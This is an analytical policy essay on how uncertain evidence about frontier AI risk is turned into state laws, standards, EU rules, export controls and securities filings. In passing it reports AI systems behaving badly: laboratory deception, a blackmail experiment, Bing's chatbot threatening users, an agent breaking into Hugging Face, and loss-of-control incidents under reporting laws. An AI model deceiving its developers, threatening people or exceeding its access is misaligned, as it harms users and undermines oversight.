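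Newsom asked three academics to lead the expert group. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Supporters of the bill might well have expected the group to argue for doing nothing.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set a lower evidence threshold than Lofgren had. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. This comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, since physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands future models. The general point still holds, because a rule against acting before harm occurs would forbid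 most safety regulation.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that evidence of some dangers had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had reported that a model had reached an early warning level for hacking. Bommasani and colleagues kept most of the hedges, acknowledging that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are and that the laboratory examples of deception probably didn't demonstrate immediate danger.

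The California report reverses one hedge. Anthropic had said that it could not rule out the need for stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The report says Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which literally means the protections might have been unnecessary. The surrounding paragraph makes the intended meaning clear, but a legislative aide who copied only that sentence would have reversed the warning.

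The group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the companies' claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. It called such measures "evidence-generating" policy. It did not endorse any particular bill.

### How high the bar should be

The case for a demanding standard came partly from the same people. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Li and 15 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This ties the amount of proof to how much a policy commits the government to, and leaves room for less committal measures on weaker evidence. The argument later appeared in a 2025 *Science* article, cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). All three leaders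 of the California group were among the article's 20 authors.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high threshold can stop the evidence from coming out. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Legislators who wait for measurements will also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good safety record can mislead them too, as the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

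Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a particular use, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, such as a requirement to register a model or report an incident, govern how developers go about it. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures.

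The two groups hardly disagree on this point. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several of the same measures four months later, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. They differ mainly over how far to trust people who ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That was a serious omission, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong. The California report is also some evidence against the suspicion that asking for more evidence is a way to stall regulation, because it recommended measures that industry lobby groups later opposed.

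The suspicion draws on the history of tobacco regulation. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own studies confirmed the harm. In public the companies stressed uncertainty and funded organisations to call for more research. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Bommasani and colleagues add that in 1966, two years after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette packs began to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied against anything stronger, although "may be", once an accurate hedge, now understated the evidence.

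Oil companies followed a similar course. Exxon's researchers predicted global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly called climate projections speculative.

To show how familiar such language is, Casper and colleagues set an unattributed passage from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress beside statements by a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a climate sceptic writing in 1990. The passages do sound alike, but honest people also say "current evidence suggests otherwise" when the evidence is thin, so a reader can't tell an honest doubter from a dishonest one by the wording. The tobacco campaign was dishonest because the companies' public statements did not match their private findings. A legislator who suspects the same of an AI company should therefore ask for its internal test results.

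Unlike the tobacco companies, leading AI developers have published alarming findings about their own products. Bommasani and colleagues decline to attribute the older industries' motives to AI developers. But companies choose which results to publish, and opponents of a rule can quote a researcher's caveats as easily as a tobacco executive could.

### The cost of guessing wrong

The opposite worry is that speculative rules do lasting damage. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would discourage companies from openly releasing models, which smaller firms and researchers depend on, because developers could be liable for what strangers did with them. She cited Meta's withholding of some advanced models from Europe as a sign of precaution's drawbacks. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the bill wrote the precautionary principle into law and would make developers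 "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

The Assembly committee later described the bill as requiring reasonable measures, which is less than a "guarantee". Wiener also replied that opponents had predicted an exodus of companies when California passed its privacy law, and that it never happened. But lost products and companies that were never founded are hard to count, so a legislature could cause these losses without noticing.

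A rule can also stay in force after the prediction behind it proves wrong. Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting early by citing the early internet, whose designers neglected security and left flaws that proved very hard to remove. The same history should make legislators cautious about early rules, because companies, auditors and regulators build their routines around a law and then have reasons to keep it. A threshold based on computing power could easily become outdated and remain in law. The Assembly committee expected that dangerous models might need less computing power as training became more efficient, in which case a fixed threshold would miss them while still burdening large, harmless ones.

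### The evidence dilemma as a sum

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described an evidence dilemma for policymakers. If they act on weak evidence, the measure may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. Both the California expert group and the Assembly committee quoted the report on this point.

A legislature can treat the choice between acting now and waiting as a decision in two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A rule adopted now would cost $4 billion and, if the danger is real, prevent $50 billion in harm. If the legislature waits, research will reveal whether the danger is real, and the legislature can then adopt the rule only if needed. By then the rule would prevent only $20 billion in harm, because some of the harm would already have happened.

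Acting now: 0.10 × $50 billion − $4 billion = $1 billion

Waiting: 0.10 × ($20 billion − $4 billion) = $1.6 billion

Acting now and waiting are both better than never acting, but waiting is the better of the two because nine times out of ten it avoids the cost of a pointless rule. Changing a single assumption can change this answer.

| Assumption changed | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
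| None | $1.0bn | $1.6bn | Wait |
| The danger has a 20% chance of being real | $6.0bn | $3.2bn | Act |
| A late rule prevents only $10bn | $1.0bn | $0.6bn | Act |
| Research misses a real danger half the time | $1.0bn | $0.8bn | Act |
| Repeal recovers half the cost if the danger proves unreal | $2.8bn | $1.6bn | Act |
| The rule costs $8bn | −$3.0bn | $1.2bn | Wait |

The option to wait also raises the chance of danger needed to justify acting now. If the legislature had to choose now or never, the rule would be worth its cost whenever that chance exceeded 8% ($4 billion ÷ $50 billion). If it can wait and learn more, acting now is better only above about 12%.

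The evidence is weak in every row, since the danger is probably not real. A legislator who insisted on strong evidence would wait in all six cases and be wrong in four, while one who always acted on a serious warning would be wrong in the other two. Legislators need to argue about how fast the harm would grow, how much research would reveal, and whether they could repeal the rule. Neither Lofgren nor Wiener gave a figure for any of these in their letters.

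The fourth row also shows the effect of strategic doubt. A company that hides its findings makes research less likely to detect a real danger, which lowers the value of waiting. If legislators don't know this is happening, they will go on believing that the first row describes their situation.

### Laws that ask for the evidence

A legislature can also pay for information before deciding on the larger rule. In the fourth row, research misses half of real dangers. If a disclosure law costing $0.1 billion raised the chance of detecting a real danger to 90%, waiting would be worth 0.9 × $1.6 billion − $0.1 billion, or about $1.3 billion. That is more than the value of acting now ($1 billion) or waiting without disclosure ($0.8 billion).

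SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results when they release a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It doesn't require them to meet any particular safety standard.

The legislature declared that unless developers take reasonable precautions, "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". It didn't have to find that a catastrophe was likely. The sentence contains a condition and two hedges, and its main claim is that people are concerned, which nobody could dispute. That is enough to justify asking questions about a technology, though it would be a poor reason to ban it.

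The committee's analysis was also candid about the limits of the evidence. It called the dangers of malicious use and loss of control "more speculative" than harms such as deepfakes, and noted that the blackmail experiment and similar results came from research settings. It was less careful with the MIT exercise, which it described at length without mentioning that the exercise had no comparison group or that trials followed. It also repeated the story of GPT-4 hiring a TaskRabbit worker but left out the researcher's role.

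The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, because the law defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". One company could treat a 1% chance of such an incident as material while another set the threshold at 10%. The law mainly requires companies to explain how they assess these risks, so the vagueness does less harm than it would in a ban, and readers can compare the companies' explanations.

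An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a stricter test. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Sherman Kent's scale put "probable" at about 75%. A court wouldn't use his scale, but few AI researchers think a catastrophe is close to that likely. The version that became law in March, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopted California's wording instead. So did the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July.

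| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | "Foreseeable and material" | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Outside audits | Dropped before passage | Dropped before passage | Required from 2028 |
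| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Reporting deadlines also set evidence thresholds. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period can begin when a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains for Illinois. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, which could let a cautious company investigate for longer before reporting.

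Audits are the largest difference. An earlier version of California's bill required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York dropped its own. Without an auditor, officials mostly have to take a company's word for how well it followed its own plan. This goes against the lesson Bommasani and colleagues had drawn from tobacco, that transparency isn't enough without independent verification.

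California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same law and did not each judge the evidence separately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. New York's legislators even copied California's finding that AI could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention", though they shortened the statement of concern, leaving out hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

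### What the reports will miss

SB 53 will provide less evidence than Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, suggested when he said it would "help give us all the evidence we need" for informed policy (quoted by the California State Senate). To win over opponents, legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under all three laws, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, unless the model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

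By that definition, OpenAI's agent could probably break into Hugging Face again without creating a duty to report. Near misses are among the most useful evidence about rare disasters, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A law meant to let legislators act before a catastrophe should require reports of incidents even when nobody is injured.

Much of the remaining information will stay out of public view. California and New York require large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, but exempt those summaries from public records laws. There are good security reasons for the exemption, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking the claims, the same problem the House committee complained about in 2023.

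Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule should discourage companies from calling a risk "very low" without grounds, but it might also encourage lawyers to replace clear estimates with phrases such as "cannot rule out", which are much harder to prove false.

California's technology department must review recent evidence every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the law's definitions. New York's new AI office must report annually from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. These reviews make it easier to correct a bad guess, although neither body can amend the statute.

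Disclosure also helps little if the harm comes too fast. If a late rule in the example would prevent only $10 billion, passing the disclosure law and then waiting is worth about $0.4 billion, less than half the value of acting now. Some of the laws' sponsors now seem to fear this. In a 2026 letter published by the California State Senate, Wiener and sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called recent model behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the leading companies to agree immediately to independently verified limits on the pace of development. Wiener had warned after the 2024 veto that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The sponsors wrote that the agreement would not replace legislation, but they no longer wanted to let the companies keep racing while governments caught up.

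## How standards bodies and regulators turn uncertain findings into requirements

California's legislature could declare that "there is concern" about advanced AI because the declaration doesn't require anyone to act. The binding parts of a law, and the standards and codes that fill in its details, have to specify what companies must do. An engineer can't follow the sentence "models might help with biological weapons" until someone rewrites it as an instruction, such as to test a model for that kind of help. Whoever drafts the instruction has to turn a matter of degree into a duty that a company either meets or fails.

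### What "may" means in a standard

The ISO/IEC directives, the drafting rules of the two main international standards bodies, have separate clauses for requirements, recommendations, permissions and possibilities. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) list the verb for each. The examples here are invented.

| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" | Binding requirement | The developer shall test the model before release. |
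| "Should" | Recommendation | The developer should hire outside testers. |
| "May" | Permission | The developer may reuse earlier test results. |
| "Can" | Possibility or ability | The model can behave differently during tests. |

A researcher who writes "the model may conceal its abilities" means that it possibly does. In a standard, "may" would mean that the model is permitted to conceal them, so the drafter has to write "can". This prevents the misreading but gives no more information about how likely concealment is.

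"May not" is more ambiguous than "may." A list of changes to the directives, reproduced by Metanorma, records that "may not" replaced "need not" as the negative form of permission. "The developer may not publish the results" could therefore mean the developer might not publish them (in a paper), is forbidden to (in ordinary rules) or doesn't have to (in a standard drafted this way).

"Shall" and "should" indicate how binding a provision is, not how likely the underlying finding is to be true. A committee can reasonably write "shall" on thin evidence if a test is cheap, and "should" on strong evidence if the remedy is prohibitively expensive. Officials therefore misread "should" if they take it as a sign that the experts were unsure.

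House style can also remove hedges. Drafting advice shared by ANSI, the American standards institute, recommends the present tense for information, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted a switch to that tense as overgeneralising. A drafter can still write the conditions into the sentence, but has to remember to.

### One finding in two systems

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. It drew on trials of AI and biological weapons that RAND and OpenAI had published only months before. The profile reported that language models had given minimal help beyond ordinary web searches, which suggested that the models of the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. This leans towards discounting the risk, since neither trial was large enough to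 rule out a moderate effect. But NIST limited its claim to the models of the time, and added that the effect of AI would depend on whether attackers were held back by a lack of information.

Drafters can often deal with a hedged finding by requiring someone to keep checking. NIST, for example, suggests that developers draw up a test plan before building highly capable models, and then check periodically for dangerous chemical, biological and hacking abilities. This advice makes sense whether the models give attackers no extra help or a lot.

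The profile is voluntary, so nobody is required to follow even the parts written as commands. NIST released a second draft of its more detailed guide to managing the misuse of powerful models for comment in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework on which the profile is based, but the changes it listed concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, not weapons.

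The EU's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards were originally due in April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only that October, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the standards were late. Following a draft gives a company no presumption of compliance, which starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

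Biological uplift mostly falls outside those standards because it concerns general-purpose models, which have their own code of practice. Hiring software is a better example of what a high-risk standard has to settle. Under a common American test, a selection process is suspect if it picks one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers measure this kind of bias and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify the probability of harm, and that 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

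A pass mark without a margin of error can hide a large risk that a product does not meet it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two products each have a measured ratio of 0.85, so both pass a minimum of 0.80. If the true ratio is distributed around the measured one in a bell curve, the chance that it is below 0.80 is 16% when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 31% when it is 0.10.

A drafter who wanted no more than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a product would have to raise the pass mark by 1.645 standard deviations:

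- with a standard deviation of 0.05, to 0.80 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.88
- with a standard deviation of 0.10, to 0.80 + 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.96

The company with the less precise test then has to meet a stricter requirement, which gives it a reason to run a better test. Without such a rule, the company faces no penalty for vague results.

### Safety margins in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to investigate dangers that are hard to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. A company can't skip one of them because the evidence is weak.

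Signatories must define in advance what level of each risk they would accept, and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model improving after the assessment, the tests failing to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. A company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability therefore has to explain how its margin covers that possibility.

Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its view that the risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This puts on record conditions that are easy to lose in a summary. For example, the reassurance in METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report depended on the models' limited abilities.

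The code doesn't fix the size of the margin or the level of acceptable risk. Companies must estimate probability and severity, but they can use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or words. Two signatories could therefore comply with very different tolerances. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a stricter, voluntary method. Assessors would trace the steps from a model's abilities to harm in society, place likelihood and severity in broad bands such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

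Bands of that kind would distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, which the climate panel's scale cannot do. But the method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a modern AI model can't be divided into components like that. The bands would make the guesses easier to compare, but a regulator would still need to ask what the guesses were based on.

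### From suspicion to a recall

The Act sets different evidence thresholds for different steps. An independent scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that harm is probable or give a numerical estimate.

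An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents or run its own evaluation, but it doesn't take a model off the market. The Commission can require safety measures on grounds of risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules partly address the evidence dilemma, because officials can investigate on suspicion alone.

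This approach rests on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act before science has settled how large a risk is. In 2002, in a case that the drug company Pfizer brought over antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's General Court held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They need the best scientific assessment the circumstances allow, even if it is inconclusive. The principle is therefore narrower in EU law than the licence to ban anything not proved safe that critics sometimes describe. Under the Commission's guidance, measures should also be proportionate and open to revision as evidence arrives.

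The code of practice invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't yet fully assess. Under the Pfizer test, evidence that a model attempted something in a controlled experiment might be enough to justify some measures, but a lack of proof that it will never happen would not. The principle doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention, so officials still need something like the break-even calculation.

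### Claude Mythos and the export-control order

American officials used a much faster process in June 2026. That April, Anthropic had restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two parts of "hacking ability", finding software flaws and exploiting them. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A regulator worried about attackers should care a great deal about the jump in exploitation, while a software company deciding whether to pay for the model might care more about the unclear gain in finding flaws.

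Neither finding establishes how much damage the model would do in the world. An attacker also has to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. Defenders can use the same abilities, but finding a flaw helps them only once someone repairs it, and repairs take time. According to *Infosecurity Magazine*, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger by November, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

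On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

Little is publicly known about the evidence behind the order. Officials may have doubted the safeguards or wanted to test them, but that is a guess based on the timing. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for public comment and court review, so the department could act without publishing a finding. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its wider framework for testing AI models.

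That framework was officially voluntary, and the executive order that created it, issued earlier in June, disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis in *Lawfare* nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice. Companies had learned to treat the framework as mandatory, reading what a standards committee would call a "may" as a "shall".

Officials may have kept their reasons secret because they had seen a serious weakness that it would have been reckless to describe, so the secrecy doesn't show that the order was wrong. But the public evidence on Mythos supports a qualified claim about one kind of hacking skill, and outsiders can't tell whether the department relied on that claim, a stronger one or something else. If the trend held, other developers' models would have reached the same level by about November, so a withdrawal could at best have gained time.

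### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The company can meet it by either observing such a speed-up or expecting one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

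Saying "Anthropic admits its AI has crossed a danger line" would overstate the claim, because it presents a forecast as an observation. Saying "Anthropic has observed nothing of the kind" would understate it, because the policy treats an expected speed-up as sufficient. METR, which had seen internal data, thought that AI was already contributing to a substantial speed-up, so whether the speed-up has been observed or is only expected is also open to dispute.

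The sentence can also matter in court. A 1995 law protects companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, meaning forecasts and plans. A company can qualify by labeling the statement as a forecast and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, but generic warnings aren't enough.

The 1995 protection excludes initial public offerings. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to rely on an older judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can make a forecast harmless to a reasonable investor. The warnings don't excuse a false statement about the present. One court compared using them this way to telling a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

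In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had said security failures could happen when, according to the investors, it already knew of one. A company that writes "could" in a securities filing about something that has already happened may have misled its investors, while an AI safety researcher who does the same in a paper is only being unclear.

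Under the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Omnicare*, a company can be liable for a sincere opinion in a registration statement if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. This gives Anthropic a reason to be careful with the phrase about observation. If it had strong evidence of a speed-up from current models and concealed it, the words "we expect" would not necessarily protect the company.

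A securities filing makes some hedges more trustworthy and others less. A specific statement about what the company has and hasn't observed can expose it to legal liability if the statement is false. A long list of things that "could" go wrong takes little effort to write and protects the company, so lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers. A legislator who finds "our models could cause catastrophic harm" among the risk factors shouldn't assume that the company thinks it likely, or that the sentence is only boilerplate.

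SEC staff can ask a company to explain a claim or disclose more, but they don't test AI models, so they can't determine whether the claim is true. Every prospectus must warn that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. An investor who sues may eventually force the company to reveal its evidence, but usually only after losing money.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported this to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. It says the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer "post-quantum"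 standards, which the US government adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

By then, governments had been issuing warnings for three days, each with slightly different wording.

| Who | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA), 2 December | "A significant threat", counting quantum computing as well | When the threat will arrive |
| NSA and two other US bodies, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | A threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but later |
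| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 3 December | "No immediate threat" | A later threat |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | A threat to governments, or a later one to everyone |

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The statements are compatible, because "significant" describes size and "immediate" describes timing. Reuters also made the conflict look sharper by reporting that the discoveries themselves posed a significant threat. The NSA applied the phrase to the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", according to the passage reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

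The summary line of Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) said that the US government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees", although the NSA had signed both statements. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the article opened by saying that, according to the government, AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption "that underpins all of modern life", whereas the agencies had written about "some cryptographic systems".

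A strange-looking feature of the warnings is that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption when the threat was not immediate. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains why this can be sensible. An organisation is already late if

years its secrets must last + years needed to change systems > years until someone can break the encryption.

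Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and will take four years to change systems, and an attack becomes practical in eight. A message sent just before the change would have to stay secret until year 14, but an enemy who had stored it could read it in year eight. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. A shop whose card payments need to stay secret for only a few months can move more slowly.

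### Different deadlines for the same discovery

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, though its cyber agency, the NCSC, put "urgent action" in its headline. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and that the deadlines "aren't optional" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

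Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is more informative than "not immediate", which could mean anything from next year to never. It suggests the companies wouldn't be comfortable relying on the old systems for much longer. But it doesn't show when they expect an attack, since they may be able to change systems faster than a government can, and they would look foolish if someone exploited a weakness they had discovered themselves.

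The reassurance also has an unstated condition. If the danger is remote partly because few people know the method, the danger will grow when someone else discovers the method. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". A minister who repeats "no immediate threat" in the summer of 2027 would be relying on an outdated assessment.

Some business leaders gave stronger warnings. *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) cites Elon Musk's statement that "older protocols are no longer secure" as an example of readers going beyond the official text. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, is harder to dismiss because he had been briefed. Tsai quotes him telling people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most secure connections. He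 may have been advising people to plan for the worst rather than describing the discovery. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by almost 14% on 3 December and then recovered to a loss of just over 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Segal presents the drop as part of the overreaction. It could have been, but investors didn't need to believe that anyone had already broken the encryption, because even a break that was "not immediate" would matter to someone who holds an asset for its future value. If a break would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else had changed, an 8% fall would match an 8% chance of a break that investors hadn't previously allowed for.

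The fall in Bitcoin's price can't be used to measure how people read the hedge, because other things had changed too. Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026) linked the fall to the warning in its headline. But The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) also mentioned a recent $6.3 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and investors were watching interest rates as well.

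By Saturday, officials were trying to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes one as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained." It describes the companies' statement and a simultaneous one from the director of national intelligence as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so the matching reassurances aren't independent evidence.

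### Who could check

Regulators differ in how far they can test a company's claim before acting on it, and in how much of that testing the public can see.

| Claim | What the regulator can do | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| A model's risks are acceptable (EU code) | Read the company's report, demand documents, run its own evaluation | Summaries, where the company publishes them |
| Mythos-class models are unusually good at hacking | Test the models, though what the Commerce Department did is unknown | Public results, which Epoch AI reviewed |
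| AI is expected to speed up AI progress greatly | Ask for fuller disclosure | The filing, and outside reviews such as METR's |
| Some current cryptography has a mathematical weakness | Have government cryptographers check the mathematics | Official statements and the companies' own deadlines |

Anyone who has the method can verify the cryptography claim more easily than the other three, because a mathematical weakness either exists or doesn't, so Whitehouse could call the discovery "valid" without a hedge. For everyone else, it is the hardest of the four to check. The companies could have given some proof without revealing the method, for instance by solving a public code-breaking challenge, but only if the attack is already practical, and they say the threat isn't immediate.

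Anthropic's expectation of faster progress is public, but regulators cannot check it today, however much access they have, because it concerns models that do not exist yet. Officials could still ask the company to write down now what it expects to observe by a given date and what result would show that it was wrong.
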